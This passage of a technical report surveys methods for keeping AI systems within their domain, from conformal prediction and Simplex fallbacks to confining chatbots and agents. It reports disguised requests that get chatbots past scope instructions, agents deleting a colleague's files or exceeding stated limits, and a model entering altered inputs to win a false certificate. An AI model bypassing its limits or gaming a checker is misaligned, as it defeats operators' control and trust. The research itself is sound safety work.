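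Their repair starts the search at a stricter threshold, shown to be safe on separate data, and lets it go only slightly further. The distance allowed depends on the safe threshold's margin, which is its coverage multiplied by the gap between the target error rate and its own. If the target is 10%, a threshold with 50% coverage and 6% errors has a margin of 0.5 × (10% − 6%) = 2%. With 1,000 examples, the less conservative of their two formulas lets the search consider 20 more answers, which could raise coverage from 50% to about 52%. Their guarantee is also weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's in one respect, since it holds on average over many possible sets of examples rather than for each threshold chosen.

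Like other statistical guarantees, these lapse when the cases change, so a hospital that buys a new scanner needs new examples.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. To get 90%, developers can run a model on 99 labelled examples and score each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new question includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

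This works if the 99 examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the threshold. This holds even if the model is poor, although its prediction sets will then be large.

A system can act when the set contains a single answer and hand the case over otherwise. However, the 90% coverage guarantee applies to all sets together. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets contain one answer and 80 of those are wrong, while only 20 of the larger sets miss the right answer. Coverage is still 90%, but the system is wrong in 16% of the cases where it acts. A developer who wants to limit that error rate needs selective prediction.

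Conformal prediction assumes that calibration data and new data are exchangeable, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, found that nonconformity scores had shifted sharply upward in the tasks where the method failed catastrophically. When scores rise this way, the threshold set before the shift excludes too many correct answers.

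Even changing software settings can do this. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models the same but changed the models' numerical precision and their temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even or more extreme. For example, if a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is right, the set includes it with the threshold above. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the right answer drops out of the set.

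Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with a coverage target of 90%. When they chose the threshold under the same settings as in the test, coverage averaged 90.2%. When they chose it under any of 11 other settings, the average fell to 63.9%, and in the worst case to 50.8%. The effect varied between models and datasets, and coverage sometimes rose instead. Developers can restore the guarantee by calculating a threshold for every setting they might use and applying the most permissive one, but this makes the sets larger.

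### Abstention in current language models

Language models can also abstain in words, without a threshold. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Abstention depended much more on the model than on whether a right answer was available. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained in 36% to 49% of responses, and ChatGPT Astra abstained in 63%. When a wrong option replaced the right answer, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. The rise was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

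Training models to reason may make this worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found something similar in models that plan tasks for robots from an image and an instruction. The models abstained on 9% to 39% of tasks designed to test abstention, and GPT 5.4 abstained less when it reasoned more. The models abstained 41% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have meant any of several objects.

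Developers can add a separate check. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a model questions itself before it answers. Without the check, GPT-5.5 answered every question in one test and got 59% right. With one version of the check, it answered 85% of the questions and got 65% of those right, so about a third of its answers were still wrong. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy at 59%, while abstaining only on questions it would have got wrong would have raised it to 69%.

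### What is learnable about unfamiliar inputs

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study learners that have only familiar examples to learn from. They prove that, in general, no such learner can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs almost as well as the best available rule for every kind of unfamiliar input, however many examples it has.

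One obstacle to detecting unfamiliar inputs is that some look the same as familiar ones. Suppose these ambiguous pictures make up 10% of familiar pictures and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, rejecting the ambiguous pictures causes errors on 9.9% of inputs, while accepting them causes errors on only 0.5%. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, rejecting them causes errors on 5% and accepting them on 25%. The best rule depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the training examples are the same in both cases, so training on them cannot determine which rule to use.

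Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. A finite sample leaves gaps, which could contain familiar inputs that the sample missed or unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable if the detectors have limited complexity and can accept infinitely many inputs. It becomes learnable under extra conditions, such as finitely many possible inputs and a rich enough family of detectors. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

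Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disprove a conjecture from the earlier paper by showing that the problem can remain even without a limit on the detector's complexity. They also show that a simple detector works if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts whatever lies within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training sample grows. The delivery vehicle's inputs probably have no such gap, because fog thickens gradually.

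*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless gives a guarantee for arbitrary test inputs, even those chosen by an adversary, using a classifier that may abstain. Suppose the correct label is "yes" between two unknown points on a line and "no" elsewhere. The "yes" examples in the training data range from 3 to 7, and the nearest "no" examples are at 1 and 9. Everything from 3 to 7 must then be "yes", and everything up to 1 or from 9 upward must be "no". The classifier abstains between 1 and 3 and between 7 and 9, so it makes no errors wherever the test inputs fall, but if they all fall in these gaps, it abstains on every one.

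For more complicated problems, their algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on nearly all the training data but disagrees on many of the new inputs. The algorithm rejects the inputs where the two disagree, because the training data doesn't determine which is right, and then repeats the search. It needs a batch of unlabeled new inputs. If it judged inputs one at a time, an adversary could find one mistake and repeat it, and no single copy would look suspicious.

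The guarantee limits errors on new inputs and rejections of familiar ones, but rejections of new inputs can reach 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the correct label for each input never changes, and that the correct rule belongs to a known family with a limited VC dimension, d. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that rules in the family can label in every possible way. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the combined rate of errors on new inputs and rejections of familiar ones shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) with n examples, so reaching 1% takes about 10,000 × d examples. That is practical for simple rules but not for a large neural network.

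These results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Fang and colleagues require the detector to identify where an input came from, using only familiar examples. Goldwasser and colleagues require only that the answers be right, and their learner also has a batch of the new inputs. Answering an unfamiliar input correctly is therefore a failure at the first task but a success at the second. Goldwasser and colleagues' learner may also abstain on any input it can't resolve, but a vehicle that abstained often would be safe only if it had a safe fallback.

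### Switching to a verified backup

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets a machine use an unverified controller by pairing it with a simpler, verified backup. In a vehicle, the main controller might be a learned driving model, which normally drives. The backup is verified to keep the vehicle safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. A switching rule gives the backup control before the vehicle leaves that set, so the guarantee still applies when the backup takes over.

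The delivery vehicle's backup could brake as hard as possible. At 40 km/h on a dry road, with a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes act, the vehicle needs 12.3 metres to stop. The switch to the backup has to happen before an obstacle is that close, because the vehicle keeps moving between checks. If the rule runs every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle covers 1.1 metres from one check to the next. With a threshold of 12.3 metres, one check could find a fallen rubbish bin 12.4 metres ahead and leave the main controller in charge. By the next check the bin would be 11.3 metres away, and the vehicle could not stop in time.

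The rule therefore has to look one check ahead. The main controller keeps control only if

d − e > v(T + t) + v²/(2μg),

where d is the measured distance to the obstacle, e is the largest possible measurement error, T is the time between checks, t is the braking delay, μ is the tyre friction and g is gravitational acceleration. The speed v is the highest the vehicle could reach before the brakes act. At 40 km/h, with a speed limiter, v is 11.1 m/s. With e = 1 metre and μ = 0.7, the right-hand side is

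11.1 × 0.4 + 11.1²/(2 × 0.7 × 9.81) = 13.4 metres,

so the measured distance must be more than 14.4 metres.

Suppose the learned model doesn't react to the bin. At a reading of 15 metres, the model keeps control. At the next check the reading is 13.9 metres, and the backup brakes. The true distance is at least 12.9 metres, so the vehicle stops at least 0.6 metres short of the bin. This works every time because a check that passes leaves more than 13.4 metres, and the vehicle covers at most 1.1 metres before the next check, which leaves the 12.3 metres it needs to stop.

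At 20 km/h, the main controller might be accelerating when the check runs. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s², the vehicle could reach 23 km/h before the brakes act, so the measured distance must be more than 6.5 metres.

In rain, μ might fall to 0.4, and the rule at 40 km/h would then require a reading of more than 21.2 metres. If the vehicle still used the dry figure, it would start braking 12.9 metres from the bin and hit it at about 25 km/h. The rain sensor can change the figure in the rule, but this is too late if the road becomes wet when the bin is already 15 metres away. The company could use the wet figure all the time, but the vehicle would then brake unnecessarily more often.

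The distance should also come from a sensor that works independently of the learned model, such as a laser scanner. Like the braking contract, the rule covers only stationary obstacles that come into view in time.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may try dangerous ones. A shield is a component that blocks dangerous actions by offering the learner only safe ones or by replacing an unsafe choice. Unlike Simplex, which hands over the controls, a shield corrects single actions and lets the learner continue.

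Engineers calculate the safe actions in advance from a model of the system. Suppose a vehicle on a road divided into cells is 5 cells from a wall and moving at 2 cells per step. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it, and then it moves at the new speed. If it accelerates to 3, it ends up 2 cells from the wall and will hit it on the next step, because it can slow only to 2. If it stays at 2, it ends up 3 cells away and can still slow to 1 and then to 0. The shield therefore forbids accelerating and permits the other two choices.

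To find every such case, software first marks the crash states as unsafe. It then marks each state from which every action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield permits only actions that are certain to avoid the marked states. The shield is only as accurate as the model, and engineers usually have to simplify the model to keep the number of states manageable.

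### When stopping is unsafe

In driving, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. Stopping keeps the vehicle from running into anything, but it can still be hit. Suppose the delivery vehicle stops just after a bend, and a driver doing 50 km/h first sees it from 30 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver covers 20.8 metres before braking and needs another 14 metres to stop on a dry road, so the car hits the vehicle at nearly 30 km/h. Stopping on a level crossing or in front of a fire station creates other dangers.

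Moving out of the way can be more dangerous than staying put. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 metres.

The company therefore needs several fallbacks and a rule for choosing between them. If rain starts while all the sensors are working, the vehicle can slow down and drive to the next parking place. If the map fails but the cameras work, it can pull in at the kerb. If the cameras fail, it may have to brake in its lane, switch on its hazard lights and call a human operator. Each option needs its own tests in the conditions that would trigger it, so the drive to a parking place needs to be tested in rain as well as on dry roads.

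Some systems can't stop when they leave their domain. An aircraft that loses its runway detector just before landing has to climb away and try again, or the pilots have to land it themselves.

The vehicle can start its fallback early when a change is gradual, such as fading light. If it needs up to ten minutes to reach a parking place, its limit for ending a trip should be above 2,200 lux by at least as much as the light can fade in ten minutes, so that it is parked by the time the reading reaches 2,200 lux.

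## Confining a general language model to one task

A general language model used outside its domain may competently do something its operator never wanted, whereas a runway detector used outside its domain makes mistakes about runways. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health-advice chatbot that declines to help with tax fraud, then helps once the user alters the request. The operator pays for such answers, may have to defend them in public or in court, and can't test the model on every subject it can write about.

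Operators can restrict a model at several points:

| Method | What it restricts | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model's behaviour in one deployment | Everything, if the model disregards them |
| Input and output filters | The requests that reach the model, or the replies that reach the user | Everything that gets past the filter |
| Scope training | The requests the model tends to answer | Most things, because the knowledge is still there |
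| Unlearning | The knowledge in a finished model | Little at first, but retraining restores it quickly |
| Data filtering | The knowledge the model acquires in the first place | Little, and retraining takes longer |
| Narrow model | All the model's skills | Any skills that survive the narrowing |
| Domain certification | The probability of each unwanted reply | Each such reply, but only with a probability below a calculated limit |

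### Instructions

The simplest method is a system prompt that describes the chatbot's job and tells it to decline everything else. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used such prompts to create 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. They then asked each assistant factual questions on other subjects, first directly and then in a form rewritten to look like part of its job.

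| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a model that scores well against one kind of disguise may still fail against others. Lei and colleagues got even flagship models to answer off-topic requests by rewording the requests further.

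Placing a reminder of the system prompt after the user's message raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and barely affected its on-topic answers. The same reminder raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals from 37% to 94%, but reduced the share of on-topic questions the model accepted from 97% to 57%. Answering one disguised question can also make a model more likely to answer others. After Llama-3.3 had answered one as a human-resources assistant, its refusal rate for such questions fell from 69% to 3%.

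### Scope training and filters

In scope training, developers adjust the model itself so that it declines off-topic requests. Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, along with instructions and a filter, in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024). In one experiment, they allowed a 7-billion-parameter model six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles, and gave it examples of mathematics and programming requests to decline. They also tested it on kinds of request in neither group, such as biology questions and recipes.

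| Method | On-topic requests refused | Mathematics and programming refused | Other off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Filter on internal values | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning trains the model to answer on-topic requests correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the rest. Preference training shows the model both kinds of reply and rewards it for choosing the right one. Circuit breakers keep the model's internal representations of on-topic requests unchanged and push those of off-topic requests far from their original values, which disrupts the model's answers to off-topic requests. The filter is a small separate classifier that reads the unchanged model's internal values and accepts or rejects the request.

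Fine-tuning mostly taught the model to refuse the kinds of request it had seen. When Yunis and colleagues swapped the groups and allowed only mathematics and programming, the fine-tuned model refused 52% of requests of unfamiliar kinds, compared with 96% with circuit breakers and 93% with the filter. Fine-tuning worked best when the off-topic examples were varied, and it also made the model better at its permitted tasks. Circuit breakers needed less variety but were much harder to tune. The results differed widely between tasks, so an operator would have to repeat the comparison for its own chatbot.

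An operator can rarely collect examples of every kind of off-topic request. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) therefore builds a filter from on-topic data alone. It warns that such a filter may wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others, and recommends combining it with other safeguards. *SCOPE* (2026) adds up evidence over a stream of requests. In tests on seven models, it quickly recognised subjects far from the permitted one but needed more requests to recognise closely related subjects, so some of those requests could get through before it recognised them as off-topic.

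Developers can put a statistical limit on how often a filter misses an attack. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for a language model that labels requests as malicious or benign. Like other statistical guarantees, this one can fail when the requests change, including when attackers adapt to the filter.

### Removing knowledge

Filters and scope training leave the unwanted knowledge in the model, where a clever prompt or some retraining may bring it out. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead kept models from learning it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on web text. A classifier marked the medical tokens (words or parts of words), and the training process hid them from the model.

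The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead weakened the effect, raising that fraction to about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. They lost a little ability in biology, which borders on medicine, and none in other subjects.

Unlearning tries to achieve this after training, by disrupting a finished model's representations of a subject. It is easier to undo than token filtering. After unlearning, Rathi and Radford needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens to retrain the largest model to the unfiltered model's level on medical text as they did after token filtering.

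Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical tokens out of a model's training data made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

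These methods require a list of what to remove, but the operator of a support chatbot has a short list of subjects to keep. Filtering out everything except text about customer support would remove most of the text from which a model learns to understand customers. Data filtering is therefore better suited to removing a few dangerous subjects than to confining a model to one job.

### Building a narrow model

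The operator could instead start with a model that has only the skills the task requires. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, show why this can be difficult. They trained small networks to decide whether 16 chosen binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. None of the 40 networks trained on this task alone learned it, even after 2 billion examples. When the training data also included four easier tasks, each using 4 of the 16 digits, 27 of 40 networks learned it. These networks could solve the easier tasks first and combine the results.

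Some narrow skills may therefore need broad training. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. A support chatbot is harder to train narrowly, because customers can phrase a complaint in so many ways.

Developers can also train a general model and then remove parts of it. Michaud and colleagues did this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and retrained what was left on Python code. For a given model size and amount of data, this worked better than training a new model, either from scratch or by imitating a larger one. But removing parts at random worked about as well, once the model was retrained, as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. The Python skills were apparently not in a separate part of the network that developers could keep while discarding the rest.

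In their small networks, wanted and unwanted skills were often entangled too. An extra training step that penalised unnecessary connections removed the unwanted skill in the example they show. They didn't test whether the language model had lost its other skills, so a smaller model that is good at Python is not necessarily confined to it.

### Domain certification

These results all depend on which requests the researchers tried. Emde and colleagues instead prove a limit that holds for every possible prompt, including attacks not yet invented.

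Let M(y|x) be the probability that chatbot M gives response y to prompt x. An atomic certificate concerns one response. It is a number ε_y such that

M(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

A domain certificate uses a single number ε for a whole set F of unwanted responses:

M(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every response y in F.

Nobody can list all of F, so in practice Emde and colleagues calculate ε for a finite sample of off-topic responses.

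The VALID algorithm uses two models. L is a capable general model that writes the responses. G is a much smaller guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain. G(y) is the probability that the guide would produce the response y without seeing the prompt. The algorithm takes a prompt x, a strictness threshold k and a maximum number of tries T.

1. Draw a response y from L, and count its tokens, N.
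2. Calculate log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)), which is large if y is much more likely under L than under the guide.
3. If the result is at most k × N, return y to the user.
4. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1. After T discarded responses, abstain.

The resulting chatbot satisfies

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The bound follows from VALID's acceptance rule, which lets it return y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). On each try, L draws y with probability L(y|x), so the chance that this try returns y is also at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over up to T tries, the chance of returning y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). The prompt x doesn't appear in this limit, so rewording the prompt can't raise it.

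Suppose a response has 10 tokens, with T = 1 and k = 2, so that 2^(kN) is 2²⁰, or about a million. If the response is on-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.05, G(y) is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, and the limit is about 10⁻⁷. If the response is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, G(y) is 10⁻²⁰ and the limit is about 10⁻¹⁴.

Suppose L gives every token in both responses a probability of 0.1. The on-topic response is then twice as likely per token under L as under the guide, and VALID accepts it because log₂ 2 = 1, which is below k. The off-topic response is ten times as likely per token, and VALID rejects it because log₂ 10 is about 3.3, which is above k. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes L more likely to write the off-topic response, the ratio increases and VALID still rejects it. VALID would accept the response if L gave each token a probability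 of 0.04 or less, but L would then write it at most once in about 10¹⁴ tries.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains:

| Permitted domain | General model | Guide's parameters | Examples of off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 (2B) | 34 million | Film reviews, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 (2B) | 109 million | News on other subjects |
| Medical question answering | Llama 3 (8B) | 184 million | Answers about geography |

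They set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic responses. In all three domains, 95% of the off-topic responses then had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰.

Like selective prediction, VALID rejects some good answers in exchange for its guarantee. In the medical domain, a certificate of 10⁻⁵ for the whole off-topic sample meant rejecting about 15% of on-topic responses. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the general model alone scored 73.4%. Emde and colleagues then counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer and VALID also accepted the correct written explanation. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰.

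A looser threshold rejects fewer good answers but weakens the limit. At k = 5.35, the value that best separated medical from other responses, VALID rejected 99% of off-topic responses and 1% of on-topic ones. But at that value, each token multiplies the limit by 2^5.35, or about 41. If the guide gives an unwanted response an average probability of more than 1/41 per token, the limit is above 1 and does not restrict the response.

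### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate limits the probability of each listed response separately, not the total probability of all unwanted responses. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and has a domain certificate of 10⁻⁹. Any one listed response should then appear at most about once in three years on average. But if the list contains 1,000 responses, the certificate allows a combined average of up to 315 appearances a year, and the list is only a sample of the possible unwanted responses.

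Adding up the limits for all unwanted responses of N tokens gives

total probability ≤ 2^(kN) · T · (probability that the guide writes any of them).

With k = 2, N = 10 and T = 1, a total below 1% would require the guide to produce an unwanted 10-token response less than about once in 100 million attempts. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take more than 300 million samples from the guide with no unwanted responses. For 20-token responses, it would take more than 300 trillion. Emde and colleagues consider the total intractable, partly because nobody can describe the unwanted set precisely.

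An answer can also be on topic but wrong. The guide is a small model with little understanding of medicine, and it often can't distinguish a statement from its opposite. It also doesn't receive the question as input. A tax chatbot may properly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, so VALID might accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the general model to repeat the subject in its answer, to give the guide more context.

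L doesn't appear in the limit, so the limit would still hold after an update to the general model, although the number of refusals could change.

### Listing an agent's permitted actions

An agent can stay on topic and still do damage. For example, a support agent that discusses only orders could refund the wrong customer. Its domain therefore has to define permitted actions as well as subjects, by stating which tools the agent may use, on which objects and up to what limit.

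Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, show what happens when the list is missing. They studied Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, in which a separate language model approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the separate model approved the deletion.

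Across the tasks, the three checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions. Stronger checkers made no fewer mistakes in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the stronger model approved fewer out-of-scope actions, but only because it declined to judge the harder cases, and Claude Code blocks an action when that happens. The main problem was missing information, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that were in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools.

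Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. For those 132 actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could complete tasks within their stated limits. When the goal lay outside those limits, the eight models tested stayed within them in only 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. An operator should therefore enforce the limits in the tools as well. If the refund tool rejects any amount over £50, a request for £500 will fail however the agent reasons about it.

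### Checking a plan in three layers

Whether an action is permitted can also depend on facts that emerge only after the agent has planned it. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers of checks, linked by assume-guarantee contracts like the one for automatic braking. Their example is a care robot whose language model plans visits to Rooms 12, 15 and 18 to check on residents and bring them water if needed.

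The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, sends the robot into a room during rest hours or takes a running camera through a bathroom. The operational layer then uses sensor data to check whether the robot is inside its operational design domain (ODD). It also sets the permitted actions and tools, the degree of autonomy and how long the robot may continue before the next check. For example, it blocks the visit to Room 15 if the room is closed for a medical procedure, and it lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor. The functional layer controls movement from moment to moment. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

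Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then

probability that all three hold ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

If each layer's guarantee holds with 95% probability, the probability that all three hold is at least 85%. For a more precise figure, the probability of the first guarantee can be multiplied by the probability of each later one, given that the earlier ones held. If those probabilities were 95%, 99% and 99%, the result would be about 93%.

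Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can do all this, because the necessary information arrives at different times. That is a good reason to check at three different times, but less clearly a reason to use three separate components. They accept that one component could contain all three stages, but think its guarantees would be harder to estimate and audit.

Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the probabilities. An agent's steps depend on one another, so formulas that assume independent trials don't apply. If several layers use the same language model, they could all fail together. Developers would also have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever they changed the model.

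### Letting a separate engine certify the result

In some fields, software can check whether the model's answer is correct as well as on topic. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, Vyas and Stoev (2026) let a language model propose designs, but only a separate physics engine can certify them. The engine is ordinary code that applies published equations. If a design fails, the engine reports which requirement it broke and by how much, and the model tries again. The process should end in one of three verdicts: certified, impossible or unknown.

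They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in five fields, including drone rotors and drug particles. The model alone produced valid designs for 26 of 50 achievable goals. With the engine, it obtained certificates for 44. Of the other six, two timed out, three stalled without a verdict, and the system wrongly declared one impossible.

A checker can work correctly and still certify an answer to the wrong problem. In one test, the model had to verify that two orbiting bodies, with masses fixed at 36 and 29 times the Sun's, had a chirp mass (a quantity calculated from the two masses) of 50. The correct value is 28.1. A naive checker let the model enter both the masses and the claimed result, so the model could enter different masses that do give 50 and receive a certificate for a different system. This happened in 19 of 45 trials.

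Vyas and Stoev solved this by having the engine read the fixed masses from the goal and calculate the result itself. The model can fill in only the values that the goal leaves open. In 80 trials with impossible goals, including 15 with a deliberate fault in the engine, this version issued no false certificates. Those trials alone would show only that the rate of false certificates is below about 4%. The design is stronger evidence because the model has no way to enter the number being tested.

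The guarantee covers only what the engine's equations describe, so a drug particle that the engine certifies as stable may still clump in the laboratory because of forces the equations leave out. The language model wasn't necessary for the simplest problems. A short program without one solved all 14 of the electrical-filter and chirp-mass targets that Vyas and Stoev tried.

A support chatbot could apply the same principle to refunds by having software read the price from the order record, so that the model can't alter it. A health chatbot could apply it to a dose calculated from a patient's weight, but not to deciding whether a vague description of chest pain calls for an ambulance.

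## Choosing how far to widen the domain at each step

A company that widens its system's domain has to decide which conditions to add and how many at once. Small steps limit what can go wrong and keep evidence from the earlier domain relevant, but each one requires a round of testing and approval.

### Choosing a direction

Suppose the delivery company wants its vehicle to drive at night and in rain. Adding night alone introduces one new combination, dry nights. Adding both at once introduces three: dry nights, wet days and wet nights. Failures are easier to explain when the company adds one attribute at a time. It still has to test wet nights as a separate step, because headlights reflect off a wet road, and tests on dry nights and wet days wouldn't show how the vehicle handles those reflections.

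Easy conditions carry less risk than hard ones, but they may add little. Light fog might be easy for the vehicle, but if it occurs in 1 encounter in 1,000, the company would need 300 million encounters on its streets to collect the 300,000 that the 3/n rule requires. Night is harder, but it comes every day, so it brings in more business and test cases accumulate quickly. The company could sensibly start with common conditions that are only slightly harder than the approved ones, and stage rare conditions on a test track.

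The company also has to find out which of its old evidence still applies. *ODD Change Management*, from the German engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes research on this problem. It covers companies that expand a small operational design domain (ODD), move a system to another region, such as from Japan to Europe, or take a warehouse vehicle onto public roads, where different regulations apply. Fraunhofer IESE found no established methods for describing ODDs in a form suited to safety engineering. Its own method links each element of the environment to the safety requirements and analyses that depend on it. When an element changes, software follows the links and lists what engineers need to review. The method also groups elements under abstract concepts such as "Humans at Risk", so engineers can compare a warehouse worker with a pedestrian.

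For the delivery vehicle's move to night driving, such a review might look like this:

| Existing evidence | Depends on light? | After adding night |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the braking distance | No | Still valid on a dry road |
| Tests of the pedestrian detector | Yes | Repeat at night |
| Figures for how often each kind of encounter occurs | Indirectly | Collect again, since different people are out at night |
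| Tests of stopping at the kerb | Yes | Repeat, since other drivers see a parked vehicle later |

The software can follow only the links that engineers have recorded. Dew can wet a road at night without rain, so the braking proof's assumption of a dry road may fail even though nobody linked that assumption to light.

### Expanding a safe set

For an attribute that varies continuously, such as speed, an algorithm can work out how far the next step may go. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, which looks for the best setting of a system without ever trying an unsafe one. The user supplies a safety threshold h, at least one setting known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the safety margin can change between nearby settings. The algorithm then works as follows:

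1. Start with the set S of settings known to be safe.
2. From the measurements so far, calculate a range for the margin at each setting x in S, with a lower limit ℓ(x) and an upper limit u(x).
3. Add to S every setting x′ for which some x already in S satisfies

   ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

   where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings.
4. Pick out the settings in S that could enlarge it if their margin were as high as u(x), and those that could still prove to be the best.
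5. Test whichever of these has the widest range, and return to step 2.

Suppose engineers test a vehicle's emergency stops in front of a dummy. The margin is the gap left between the two, and it must be at least 2 metres. Tests at 30 km/h show a margin of at least 6 metres, and the engineers believe that each extra km/h costs at most 0.5 metres. At a higher speed v, the margin is then at least

6 − 0.5 × (v − 30) metres,

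which stays at 2 metres or more up to 38 km/h. The engineers may therefore test at 38 km/h but not at 39. If they measure a margin of at least 4 metres there, the limit rises to

38 + (4 − 2)/0.5 = 42 km/h.

If the margin had fallen as fast as the bound allows, it would have been only 2 metres at 38 km/h, and the expansion would have ended there. The steps get shorter as the margin approaches the threshold.

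The engineers can also divide the spare margin between attributes. If each millimetre of rain per hour uses up at most another metre of that margin, the 4 spare metres at 30 km/h would allow 38 km/h on a dry road, or 34 km/h in rain of 2 millimetres per hour.

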